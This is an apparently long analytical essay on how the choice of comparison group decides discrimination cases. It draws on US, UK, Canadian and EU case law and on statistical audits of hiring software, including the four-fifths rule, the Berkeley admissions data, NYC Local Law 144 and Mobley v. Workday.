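The figures on contributions and benefits are harder to dismiss, because they suggest that the scheme as a whole was no worse for women than for men. But Jaramillo was complaining about a disadvantage in one part of the scheme, and the money that other women received for other illnesses did nothing for her. Brennan's comparison captures that loss if pregnancy belongs in the same category as conditions such as gout, whereas Stewart emphasised its "unique characteristics".

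The Supreme Court later applied the same reasoning to the federal law on discrimination at work, and Congress overturned that result with the Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978. *Geduldig* remained the Court's reading of the Constitution. In *Pregnancy Classifications are Sex-Based Classifications*, Gutenplan (2023) called for the Court to overrule it, describing it as a roadblock to any new constitutional protection for reproductive rights after the Court ended the right to abortion in 2022.

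### A police officer and her male colleagues

Chief Inspector Shamoon of the Royal Ulster Constabulary, then the police force of Northern Ireland, used to appraise other officers. After some of them complained about how she did it, the officers' union asked her superintendent to take the task away from her, and he agreed (Barnett, 2003). Two male chief inspectors in comparable posts continued to do appraisals.

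The employment tribunal compared her with these two men, found that the superintendent had treated her less favourably, and inferred that her sex was the reason. The Northern Ireland Court of Appeal rejected the comparison because nobody had complained about the two men. According to the Law Gazette's *Employment law*, the judges said that the relevant circumstances are those a reasonable person would give some weight to when deciding how to treat somebody.

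In the House of Lords case *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003), the law lords agreed that the men Shamoon compared herself with were not proper comparators. The statute required the two people's circumstances to be the same or "not materially different". XpertHR's *Sex discrimination* explains that a tribunal may use a hypothetical man if no real one fits. The right comparator for Shamoon was a hypothetical male chief inspector who had attracted similar complaints. She lost because there was no evidence that such a man would have kept his appraisal duties.

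The closer match can hide discrimination, although it seems fairer to the superintendent, who may simply have been responding to the complaints. Suppose officers complain more readily about a woman's criticism than about a man's. An imaginary man with as many complaints as Shamoon would then have to be a worse appraiser than she was, so comparing her with him would leave out the effect of her sex on the complaints. Lord Hope, another of the judges, warned that the choice of relevant characteristics must not defeat the legislation's purpose of eliminating discrimination against women.

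### Canada's mirror comparator

Canadian judges went further than British judges in making the comparison group a formal requirement, then partly abandoned that requirement. They did so in cases on section 15(1) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the constitutional guarantee of equality.

*Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989) was about a man whom the province's law society refused to admit because he was not a citizen. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *R. v. Withler (Canada) Attorney-General*, the comparison group was lawyers who were citizens. Compared with them, Andrews was at a disadvantage because of his citizenship, and he won his case. Justice William McIntyre wrote that one can recognise inequality only by comparing people's conditions, but he rejected the formula of treating likes alike. Under that formula, the law society could have replied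 that non-citizens are not like citizens and that it treated all non-citizens the same.

Ten years later, in *Law v. Canada*, the judges said that the complainant's own choice of comparison group was the natural starting point, but that a court could correct it. The Supreme Court of Canada used this power to decide *Hodge v. Canada (Minister of Human Resources Development)* (2004). Betty Hodge had lived with a man for over twenty years without marrying him. She left him, she said, because he was violent and she feared for her safety. He died five months after their final separation, and the government refused her a survivor's pension because an unmarried partner qualified only if she was living with the contributor when he died. A wife who had separated from her husband could still qualify.

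Hodge compared herself with separated wives and argued that she had lost a pension because she hadn't married. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that separation ends an unmarried partnership, while a separated married couple remain married and keep legal obligations to each other. Hodge was therefore a *former* partner, and the right comparison was with a divorced wife. Neither received a pension, so there was no distinction by marital status.

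Under Justice Ian Binnie's general test, the right comparison group "mirrors" the complainant in every characteristic relevant to the benefit except the personal one on which she bases her claim. He acknowledged that choosing the wrong group at the start could "doom" the whole analysis.

Binnie's application of the test is open to question. If a wife had left her husband for good on the same day and for the same reason that Hodge left her partner, the two women would differ only in that one had married, which is the ground on which Hodge said the government discriminated. Binnie answered that marriage carries continuing legal duties, and that Hodge hadn't shown that the law's definition of an unmarried partner was itself discriminatory.

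Three weeks later, the Supreme Court of Canada decided *Auton (Guardian ad litem of) v. British Columbia (Attorney General)* (2004). The province had refused to fund an intensive behavioural therapy for autistic preschool children. The families compared the children with non-disabled children and with adults who had mental illnesses, and the lower courts found discrimination. But the therapy was not one of the core services that the law required the province to fund, and according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database, it was still new and controversial.

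The Supreme Court built these facts into the comparator, who had to be someone with no disability, or a disability that was not mental, who sought and received funding for a non-core therapy that was important to their health and only recently recognised. The families lost because they couldn't show that the province treated such people better, though it isn't obvious that many such people existed.

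In *Withler v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada moved away from requiring a closely matched comparison group. Two widows sued on behalf of a group whose husbands had been civil servants or members of the armed forces. Each widow received a lump sum when her husband died, but the government reduced it by ten per cent for every year he had lived past 60 or 65, depending on the plan. The widows argued that this was age discrimination.

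The older widows wanted to be compared with surviving spouses who received the full lump sum and also qualified for a survivor's pension. A dissenting judge in the court below accepted this group and would have ruled for the widows, according to an extract on the legal research site Alexi. The government argued that the lump sum mainly protected young families who had no pension yet, whereas older widows had one. The widows' choice of group was shrewd because this argument didn't explain why people who also had a pension should receive the full sum.

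Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin and Justice Rosalie Abella refused to settle the case by choosing a group, and gave several reasons for distrusting mirror comparators. The definition of the group may decide the outcome before anyone asks whether the law does harm. Judges may look for sameness when they should look for disadvantage. Someone who faces several kinds of discrimination at once may have no counterpart who differs in only one respect, and someone with unusual needs may have no counterpart at all. Complainants also spend time and money gathering evidence about one group, only for an appeal court to choose another.

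The judges stopped requiring a mirror comparison group and asked instead whether the law makes a distinction based on a protected ground, such as age, and, if so, whether that distinction perpetuates disadvantage or prejudice or rests on a stereotype. The widows easily showed a distinction based on age, but their claim failed on the second question. The judges considered the lump sum together with the pensions and health plans, and accepted that the package broadly met the needs of each age group, without requiring a perfect fit for every widow.

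### The circularity objection

The table sets out the comparison that decided each case and an alternative, with the verdict under each.

| Case | Comparison used | Discrimination? | Alternative | Discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Andrews* | Lawyers who were citizens | Yes | Other non-citizens | No |
| *Geduldig* | People who weren't pregnant | No | Men, with all their disabilities covered | Yes |
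| *Shamoon* | An imaginary man with similar complaints against him | No | Two men without complaints | Yes |
| *Hodge* | Divorced spouses | No | Separated married spouses | Yes |
| *Auton* | People who received funding for new, non-core therapies | No | Non-disabled children and mentally ill adults | Yes |
| *Withler* | All age groups, across the whole package of benefits | No | Spouses with the full lump sum and a pension | Yes, for the dissenting judge |

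In *Shamoon*, *Hodge* and *Auton*, the judges insisted on a closer match than the complainant had proposed. One can always ask for a closer match, but a comparator who shares every feature that led to the bad treatment will have been treated the same way, so nothing will ever count as discrimination. If the comparator can differ in almost all of those features, nearly every difference in treatment will look like discrimination. So one needs a way to decide which features the comparator must share.

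A feature counts if it might justify the worse treatment or innocently explain it. But whether anything justifies or innocently explains the treatment is what the comparison was supposed to reveal. According to the circularity objection, we therefore can't choose a comparator without already having a view about whether there was discrimination. The comparison then only repeats that view. (The philosopher Lily Hu makes a related objection to "but for" tests, which ask what would have happened but for a person's race or sex.)

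A British housing case clearly shows the difficulty of choosing a comparison group. Mr Malcolm, who had schizophrenia, rented a flat from the London Borough of Lewisham. He sublet it, which his tenancy agreement forbade, and the council moved to evict him, as theHRDIRECTOR's *House of Lords decision has major implications for discrimination law* reports. The statute on disability discrimination prohibited treating a disabled person less favourably, for a reason related to the disability, than "others to whom that reason does not or would not apply". Times Higher Education's *House of Lords overrules accepted thinking in disability discrimination law* observes that the outcome therefore depended on who these others were.

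If the comparison group was tenants who had not sublet, the council had clearly treated Malcolm worse, since it didn't evict tenants who kept to their agreements. If the group was tenants without a disability who had sublet, the council would have evicted them too. Claimants can almost always show less favourable treatment under the first comparison, but almost never under the second. In 2008 the law lords chose the second, overruling an earlier decision of the Court of Appeal.

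### Starting with the reason

Lord Nicholls stated the objection precisely in *Shamoon*. Tribunals normally asked first whether the employer had treated the complainant less favourably than a comparator, and then asked why. He pointed out that tribunals sometimes can't answer the first question before the second. The complaints against Shamoon were a material difference between her and the two men only if they were the reason she lost her duties. If the superintendent had ignored the complaints and acted because of her sex, the difference was immaterial and the men were valid comparators.

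Hypothetical comparators don't remove this difficulty. If a woman's treatment is compared with that of an imaginary man, someone still has to decide what he is like. Nicholls added that a tribunal can't know whether he would have fared better until it has worked out why the woman fared as she did. British complainants continue to rely on hypothetical comparators, though. *Direct discrimination claims* (Bowen, 2025) discusses a council employee who relied on one after the council transferred her from her post as head of service and investigated her.

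His remedy was for tribunals to focus on the reason from the start. To find out whether the superintendent removed her duties because she was a woman or because of the complaints, a tribunal can look at what he said, when he acted, and how he had handled earlier complaints about men. Once it knows the reason, it can easily describe the comparator. This fits Gardner's view that imagining other people is a way of finding out why someone acted.

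Starting with the reason avoids the circularity when the dispute is about somebody's motives, because there is evidence of motives besides the comparison. It doesn't help with *Geduldig*. Everyone in that case knew that the state had left out normal pregnancy and that it justified this by cost. The justices disagreed about whether singling out pregnancy is a way of singling out women, and more evidence about the officials' thinking wouldn't have settled that.

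### Starting with the purpose of the benefit

Binnie proposed starting with what the legislature was trying to achieve. If a benefit has a purpose, the people to compare are those it would serve, and one can often identify them without first deciding whether anyone discriminated.

Workers in Nova Scotia with chronic pain alleged that the workplace injury compensation scheme discriminated against them. They compared themselves with people whose chronic pain came from injuries outside work, who could sue for damages. The judges rejected this comparison because the scheme didn't cover those people. The workers still won when compared with other people injured at work. The scheme's purpose determined the comparison group, but not whether the scheme could treat chronic pain differently.

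Binnie saw the danger in relying on the legislature's definition of who should benefit, since a pension reserved for white Protestant men would treat all white Protestant men equally. He therefore said that the comparison must include everyone "potentially entitled" to equal treatment, whatever the statute says. But a judge then has to decide who is potentially entitled, and how the law's purpose is stated may already determine the answer.

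In *Hodge*, who belonged in the group depended on how the court described the purpose of a survivor's pension. If the purpose is to support people who depended financially on the dead contributor, a woman who had recently left him could well belong. Binnie allowed that Hodge may still have been partly dependent, but he described the purpose as helping couples who had mutual legal rights and obligations at the time of death, which excluded her.

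The scheme in *Geduldig* also had two possible purposes. Under California's statute, it was meant to compensate for lost wages and reduce suffering, and Brennan noted that a pregnant woman loses wages like anyone else who can't work. The majority emphasised the aim of keeping the insurance fund self-supporting and affordable for low-paid workers. Both descriptions were accurate. Appealing to purpose works well when people agree on a purpose that doesn't mention the disputed trait. Otherwise they will disagree about the purpose for the same reasons that they disagree about the comparison group.

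### Asking about disadvantage directly

The Canadian judges in *Withler* took a different approach, and the British Parliament did something similar after Malcolm's case. The Equality Act 2010 has a provision on disability that requires no comparator. Under it, anyone who treats a disabled person unfavourably because of something that arose from the disability must show that the treatment was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. If a tenant's illness led him to sublet, a landlord who evicts him for it must now justify the eviction, and can no longer win just by showing that other tenants who sublet would also have had to leave.

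A defendant can sometimes win merely by narrowing the comparison group. The Supreme Court of Canada dealt with this problem in 2012, in the case of Jeffrey Moore, a dyslexic pupil in British Columbia. The judges saw that if they compared him only with other pupils with special needs, the province could neglect all of them equally and never face a claim. They declined to use a comparator group at all, which helped Moore's case.

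Under the direct approach, judges must still decide which differences justify worse treatment. In Britain they ask whether the treatment is proportionate, and in Canada whether it perpetuates disadvantage. They also still make comparisons. The judges in *Withler* required the widows to show that the law denied them something it gave to others. They also noted the trial judge's finding that surviving spouses were better able than most Canadians to meet their expenses, which is a comparison with a very broad group. But under the direct approach, judges have to argue openly about justification, which they might otherwise have settled by how they defined the comparison group.

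### How serious the circle is

Altman's rule has the advantage of openly treating the choice of a comparison group as a moral decision. That choice would be circular if the only reason for it were the verdict it produced. But his argument about Kansas starts from the duty of a state that educates its citizens to educate them equally well, which people can accept before they know how the schools compare. This duty identifies white citizens as the comparison group, and inspecting the schools can then show whether the state has met it.

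The objection does show that a comparison can't persuade someone who rejects the principle behind it. Stewart and Brennan could have exchanged figures indefinitely without agreeing on whether a workers' insurance scheme should cover pregnancy.

A Canadian child welfare case shows how a principle can determine the comparison group when similarity does not. The federal government funds child welfare services for First Nations children on reserves, while the provinces provide them for other children. In 2007 a children's advocacy society complained that the federal government discriminated by race in providing these services. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal dismissed the complaint in March 2011 because it could find no comparison group, since the federal government provided such services to nobody else.

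A rule that allows comparisons only between people treated by the same agent would support that dismissal. Altman's rule would not, because all these children live under the same overarching political structure. A Federal Court judge set the dismissal aside in 2012, relying heavily on *Withler*. She held that a comparison group was not essential, but also noted that the federal government had committed to matching provincial standards on reserves. That commitment made children off reserve a suitable comparison group, although a different government looked after them. In 2016 the tribunal found that the federal government had discriminated.

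## How much can the comparison group change the numbers?

When a rule or a computer program sorts thousands of people, disputes are more often about whom to count than about who resembles the complainant. Suppose a town has 50,000 men and 50,000 women, and an employer there uses a screening tool, software that reads job applications and picks which ones a recruiter will see. Of the 600 men and 400 women who apply, the tool selects 120 men and 60 women. The advertisement asked for a trade certificate, which 400 of the male applicants and 200 of the female applicants hold, including everyone the tool selects.

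One can check whether women do worse by comparing selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, so it depends on who is in the group.

| People counted | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the town | 120 of 50,000 (0.24%) | 60 of 50,000 (0.12%) | 0.5 |
| Applicants | 120 of 600 (20%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 0.75 |
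| Applicants with the certificate | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.0 |

All three ratios are correct. Women in the town are two thirds as likely as men to apply. Female applicants are three quarters as likely as male applicants to hold the certificate (50 per cent against 67 per cent). Among certificate holders, the tool selects women and men at the same rate. Multiplying these figures (2/3 × 3/4 × 1) gives 1/2, the ratio for the whole town. The choice of pool therefore determines which of these steps the employer is held responsible for.

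### What each pool assumes

Using the whole town as the comparison group assumes that women would apply as often as men, and be as well qualified, if the employer treated them fairly. That is plausible for work that almost anyone can do, but not for a job that requires years of training.

One clear advantage of the wider count is that it includes people who never applied. In *Feryn*, the European Court of Justice (the EU's highest court) considered a firm that had announced it wouldn't hire immigrants. The judges did not require proof that the firm had turned anyone away, because such an announcement was likely to deter people from applying. A count of applicants would leave out the people it deterred.

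Lawyers often choose a comparison group narrower than the whole population but broader than the applicants, such as people who already do similar work. In *Handloser v. HCL Techs. Ltd*, a California lawsuit against a technology company, the plaintiffs' expert reported that 45.68 per cent of the roughly 43,000 people HCL had hired in the United States were Indian, compared with 9.61 per cent of American workers in similar occupations. This comparison assumes that a fair employer would hire Indian workers in roughly the same proportion as they appear in those occupations. If Indian workers were especially likely to apply to HCL, comparing its hires with its applicants would give a smaller gap.

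People who agree to compare against the qualified workforce can still disagree about which area to include. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the US Supreme Court considered a suburban school district near St. Louis where 3.7 per cent of the teachers hired over two years were Black. Black teachers made up 15.4 per cent of all teachers in the surrounding county and the city combined, but 5.7 per cent in the county alone. The gap was large with the city included and small enough to be due to chance without it. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether to include the city.

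Counting applicants takes the decision to apply as given. It also assumes that the men and women who apply are about equally suitable, or that any difference between them shouldn't matter. An employer can therefore worsen its figures by encouraging women to apply. If a recruitment campaign brought in 200 more women without the certificate, and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall from 15 to 10 per cent and the ratio from 0.75 to 0.5, although the tool had not changed and no woman had lost a place.

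Counting only certificate holders avoids this problem but assumes that the certificate is a fair requirement. That assumption is reasonable for a crane operator's licence if the job is operating a crane. But if the job is stacking shelves, women might complain about the certificate requirement itself, and the comparison hides its effect. If the justices in *Griggs* had counted only the applicants who met Duke Power's diploma or test requirement, they would have left out the people it excluded.

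The equal rates among certificate holders are therefore evidence of equal treatment only after the certificate requirement is applied. We can't use them to judge whether the employer should have required the certificate, which depends on whether people need it to do the job well and whether another requirement would work as well.

A useful certificate can also pass on an earlier unfairness. For example, the only course in town might meet in the evening, when many women are looking after children. Women would then have a complaint about access to the course, but it isn't obvious that the employer should answer it. People who think an employer is responsible only for its own choices will count only certificate holders. Those who think it shouldn't pass on disadvantages that others created will count all applicants, unless the job really requires the certificate.

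In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that a fair overall result doesn't justify an unfair step in the selection process. Connecticut required state employees who wanted promotion to pass a written test, which about 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. Black employees who had failed the test could still pursue their claims, because the law protects individuals' opportunities and not only their group's final share. By the same reasoning, women without the certificate could challenge the requirement even if the employer later offset its effect by favouring women who had it.

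### The four-fifths rule

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, set out a rule of thumb for deciding when a gap in selection rates deserves attention. If a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different effect on a race, sex or ethnic group. The employer may then have to show that its selection procedure is related to the job.

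Among the town's applicants, men have the highest selection rate, at 20 per cent. Four fifths of that is 16 per cent, and women's rate is 15 per cent, so the tool fails the four-fifths test. It would pass if it selected four more women. The certificate requirement alone also fails, with a ratio of 0.75, but the tool passes easily when the comparison includes only certificate holders.

It matters that the rule applies to selection rates rather than rejection rates. The tool rejects 85 per cent of the women and 80 per cent of the men, a gap of five percentage points. An employer could truthfully say that women are only 6 per cent more likely than men to be turned down, while a critic could say, just as truthfully, that they are 25 per cent less likely to be chosen.

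By contrast, when a rule lets most people through, comparing the shares who qualify makes the disparity look small. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered a British law under which employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. Men met the condition at a rate of 77.4 per cent and women at 68.9 per cent, so women's rate was 0.89 of men's, which would pass the four-fifths rule. But 31.1 per cent of women and 22.6 per cent of men did not meet it, so women were about 38 per cent more likely to go without protection. The judges compared the shares who qualified and thought the difference too small to indicate sex discrimination.

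A ratio also doesn't reflect the number of people involved. With 1,000 applicants in the town, chance alone would produce a gap of at least five percentage points about 4 per cent of the time. With 100 applicants, success for 12 of 60 men and 6 of 40 women would give the same ratio of 0.75, but chance would produce a gap that large about half the time. One more successful woman would raise the ratio to 0.875. Under the guidelines, regulators may disregard a low ratio based on small numbers. They may also act on a ratio above four fifths if the difference is statistically and practically significant or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying.

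The exception for high ratios matters for software that many employers share. Suppose a tool processes 60,000 men and 40,000 women and selects 20 per cent of the men and 17 per cent of the women. The ratio is 0.85, which is above four fifths, but the tool would have selected 1,200 more women if it had selected them at the same rate as men.

### Berkeley's graduate admissions

The best-known example of the comparison group changing the numbers comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to its graduate programmes, and Berkeley admitted 44 per cent of the men and 35 per cent of the women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. The women's admission rate was just below four fifths of the men's. The Berkeley researchers Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell then looked at the departments separately in a 1975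 *Science* article. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* reproduces the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
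| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Together, the six departments admitted a much smaller share of women than of men. But four of the six admitted a larger share of women, and the other two admitted only a slightly smaller share. Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants, and about half of the men but only 7 per cent of the women applied there. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

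To correct for where people applied, one can ask what the admission rates would have been if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions. The University of Pennsylvania calculation weights each department's admission rates for men and women by its total number of applicants, and gives 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell pooled Berkeley's data in a way that allowed for departments, and found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

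The departmental figures are the right ones for judging the admissions committees, because each department made its own decisions and no committee could control who applied to it. They don't settle whether women had an equal chance of graduate study, although people often treat them as simply the true figures. Bickel and his colleagues noted that the departments that were easier to enter tended to require more mathematics, and they blamed earlier stages of education for steering women away from them. Women who applied to the departments that were harder to enter were in much the same position as the townswomen without a certificate.

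Someone might also hold the university responsible for how many places it gave each department. If it had funded extra places in mathematical subjects because more men studied them, comparing men and women within departments would not reveal it. The departmental figures also don't account for qualifications. The 108 women who applied to department A may have been unusually strong, in which case their 82 per cent admission rate wouldn't show that the committee favoured them.

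### When the groups are too large

Dividing the Berkeley applicants removed an apparent disadvantage, but dividing a pool can also reveal a disadvantage. Suppose another tool screens 100 people in each of four groups.

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 selected | 40 selected | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Black | 40 selected | 20 selected | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| White and Black together | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

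The tool selects Black women and white men at half the rate of white women and Black men. An auditor who compares only men with women, or only white people with Black people, finds identical rates because the differences cancel out in the totals. Computer scientists call this "fairness gerrymandering", by analogy with drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, distinguish additive discrimination, in which a Black woman suffers separately as a Black person and as a woman, from intersectional discrimination, in which she suffers specifically as a Black woman. If the tool discriminates at all, it does so only intersectionally, and EU law handles such cases badly.

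David Parris worked for Trinity College Dublin, whose pension scheme paid a survivor's pension to a civil partner only if the couple had entered the partnership before the employee turned 60. Parris had been with his partner for 30 years, but the law did not let them become civil partners until after he had turned 60. The rule therefore excluded gay employees of his generation in particular. In 2016 the European Court of Justice held that a rule can't discriminate through the combined effect of sexual orientation and age if it does not discriminate on either ground alone. By that reasoning, the Black women whom the tool rejected would have no claim, since its results are equal by race and by sex.

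One remedy is to check every combination, but the groups quickly become very small. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 groups. Dividing each by age (over or under 40) and disability makes 56, so 1,000 applicants would average about 18 to a group. If the tool selects 18 per cent of applicants, it will pick about three people from a typical group, and one person more or less would change that group's rate by a third. With enough groups, some will have low rates by chance.

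An auditor therefore has to choose which combinations to check, and can't do so on statistics alone. Social salience is a reason to check Black women before left-handed men from the north of the town. However, a tool may disadvantage people with a combination of traits that nobody thought to list.

### The reach of the rule

European judges have tried to use the disputed rule to determine who belongs in the pool. Debra Allonby was a part-time lecturer at a Lancashire college that ended its part-time lecturers' contracts and brought them back through an agency. She wanted to compare her pay with that of a man the college still employed, and she also objected to her exclusion from a teachers' pension scheme.

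In *Allonby* (2004), the European Court of Justice rejected a comparison between Allonby's pay and a man's. The college paid him and the agency paid her, so no "single source" was responsible for the difference and able to correct it. The pension condition came from national legislation, so for that claim the judges considered all the teachers the legislation covered. Wachter and colleagues explain that the scope of the contested rule determines both the disadvantaged group and its comparison group.

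This resembles the idea that a comparison should include only people whom the same agent treats differently, though here the agent may be a parliament. It sometimes gives a clear answer. For example, the European judges refused to rely on figures showing that most part-time workers in Berlin were women, because the disputed rule applied throughout Germany.

In the town, the answer depends on which rule the women challenge. If they challenge how the tool ranks certificate holders, the rule applies only to certificate holders, and the ratio is 1.0. If they challenge the certificate requirement, the rule applies to at least all applicants, and arguably to everyone who would have applied without it. *Allonby* ties the pool to the complaint, which is better than choosing a pool for its result. But complainants can still choose which rule to challenge, and they may not know enough about the software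 to identify the one that hurt them.

Wachter and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with Amazon, which abandoned an experimental hiring tool that favoured men for technical jobs. The comparison group could arguably be the global population, since people anywhere in the world can see an Amazon job advertisement. It could also be only the people who applied, or only those who met the minimum requirements. Wachter and colleagues think each choice is arguable and that the decision has to depend on the facts of the case.

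### Why Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell think fairness can't be automated

Wachter and colleagues argue that a software developer cannot program EU law's test for discrimination into a hiring tool, because the law, by design, leaves too much for judges to decide case by case. Judges choose which groups to compare and decide how serious the harm is and how large the gap must be. Their rulings use phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more" women than men, and seldom give figures. The figures they do give vary with the case. The court treated a rule as suspect when women made up 80 per cent of those affected in one case and about 87 per cent in others, while one of its legal advisers thought 60 per cent would probably be quite insufficient.

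The judges have also been inconsistent about which people to look at. In *Seymour-Smith* they said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the condition with the same proportions for women. Wachter and colleagues call this the court's "gold standard" and show that the court often departs from it. When part-time staff in the Bavarian civil service challenged a promotion rule, the judges noted that 87 per cent of the part-timers were women but did not calculate the same figure for full-timers. In *Bilka*, a case about a department store that excluded part-timers from its pension scheme, they disregarded the store's evidence that women made up 72 per cent of its staff but received 81.3 per cent of its pensions.

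Looking only at the people who lose out can be badly misleading. The tool in the town rejects 480 men and 340 women, so women are 41 per cent of those rejected. Anyone checking whether the tool hurts "far more women than men" would find that it hurts more men.

Wachter and colleagues do not object to the judges' flexibility, because what counts as unfair depends on a country's history and on the situation. They worry that if the test were built into software, a developer who wrote in a fixed pool and threshold would be making a decision that EU law gives to judges, and might well choose the version that suits the company. They add that people are less likely to sense that something is wrong when software discriminates against them. Employees can see which colleagues get promoted, but job seekers rarely know how a program ranked the other applicants or which advertisements it never showed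 them.

They therefore want statistics to play a larger part in European cases, and propose a standard measure they call conditional demographic disparity. The first step is to compare a group's share of the people who lost out with its share of the people who succeeded. Women are 41.5 per cent of the applicants the tool rejects and 33.3 per cent of those it selects, a disparity of about 8 percentage points. Because the measure uses both shares, the gap is the same size whether the decision is seen as selecting or rejecting people, which avoids the contrast between 0.75 and 1.06.

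The next step is to repeat the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Among certificate holders, women make up a third of those rejected (140 of 420) and a third of those selected (60 of 180), so the disparity is zero. The tool selects nobody without a certificate, so that group has no selected people to compare with those rejected.

Where there are several groups, one can summarise them with an average weighted by size:

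CDD = (1/n) × Σ nᵢ(Dᵢ − Aᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of people in group i, n is the total, Dᵢ is women's share of the unsuccessful people in that group, and Aᵢ is their share of the successful ones. A positive result means women are over-represented among the unsuccessful. In Berkeley's six largest departments combined, women were 46 per cent of the people rejected and 32 per cent of those admitted, a disparity of 14 points. Averaging across departments gives a disparity of about minus 2 points, slightly in women's favour.

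An average can hide as much as a total does. If one Berkeley department had treated women very badly and another had favoured them, the two effects could have cancelled out in the average, as race and sex did in the example of Black women. The average needs to appear alongside the figures for each department.

Deciding what to condition on is harder. The disparity in the town is 8 points or zero, depending on whether we group applicants by the certificate, and the formula can't be used to determine whether the certificate is a fair requirement. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit. They want a consistent way to produce evidence for judges to interpret. Their measure is most useful if a company reports it with and without each condition, so that a judge can see which requirement accounts for the gap.

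### Which pool New York's auditors count

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law on testing hiring software for bias. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated tools to screen candidates in the city to have had an independent audit within the past year and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group, as in the four-fifths rule. Auditors do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined, so an audit would show the low rate for Black women.

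The audit covers the people the tool assessed. If the employer in the town runs all 1,000 applications through the tool, it must publish a ratio of 0.75 for women. If a clerk first discards every application without a certificate, the tool assesses only 600 people and the ratio becomes 1.0. The same people get through in both cases, but the second audit leaves out the women without certificates.

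The ratio also depends on what counts as success. Some tools score people without selecting anyone, and auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 310 of the 600 men and 190 of the 400 women in the town score above it. Women's ratio would be 0.92, even though they are much less common among the top scorers whom the employer interviews.

The city sets no minimum ratio, and an auditor may leave out any group below 2 per cent of the data. The required categories exclude age and disability. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. But in December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that found the city's enforcement ineffective.

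### The pool in *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American lawsuit over hiring software centres on age. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through a platform run by Workday, a recruitment software company, and every application failed. He sued in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims go ahead, according to Dorrian in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

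In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limits the invitation to people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020, whose applications its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and whom it did not recommend. To show disparate impact, they must prove the system disadvantages applicants over 40, which requires comparing those applicants with the younger ones it assessed.

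Workday wanted a narrower group, arguing that people who lacked the minimum qualifications for the jobs they sought did not belong in the case. Lin answered that people can bring a disparate impact claim without proving they were qualified, though their qualifications may affect how much compensation they can get. The harm was having to compete on unequal terms, which an applicant can suffer without being the best candidate. In the town, this reasoning would favour starting from all applicants, which gives the ratio of 0.75. Lin left open whether Mobley will have trouble proving his case with figures that mix qualified and unqualified people.

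The two sides also disagree about whether to divide the data by employer. Workday said the effect of its tools would vary from one customer to another. Lin replied that in nearly every large case of this kind, some units show a smaller effect than others or none, and that this doesn't defeat a claim against a single policy with a measurable overall effect. Lin's reasoning is consistent with the Berkeley analysis, though it leads to the opposite result. Berkeley's departments made their own decisions, so there was reason to look at them separately, but Mobley alleges that one system influenced decisions at all the employers, which is a reason to pool their data.

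Pooling still carries the risk seen at Berkeley. If older people tend to apply to employers that reject nearly everyone, they will have a lower success rate overall even if the software ignores age. An expert could test for this by comparing older and younger applicants within each employer and then combining the results. This still evaluates the software as a single system, but doesn't mix jobs that are easy to get with jobs that are hard to get.

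Lin also left the parties to settle what counts as a recommendation. One of Workday's tools rates the match between an applicant's skills and a job as strong, good, fair or low. Counting only "strong" as a success could produce a very different ratio from counting "good" as well. The ratio also depends on the division at 40, which comes from the federal age discrimination law. A tool that treated people in their forties well and people in their sixties badly might look almost neutral.

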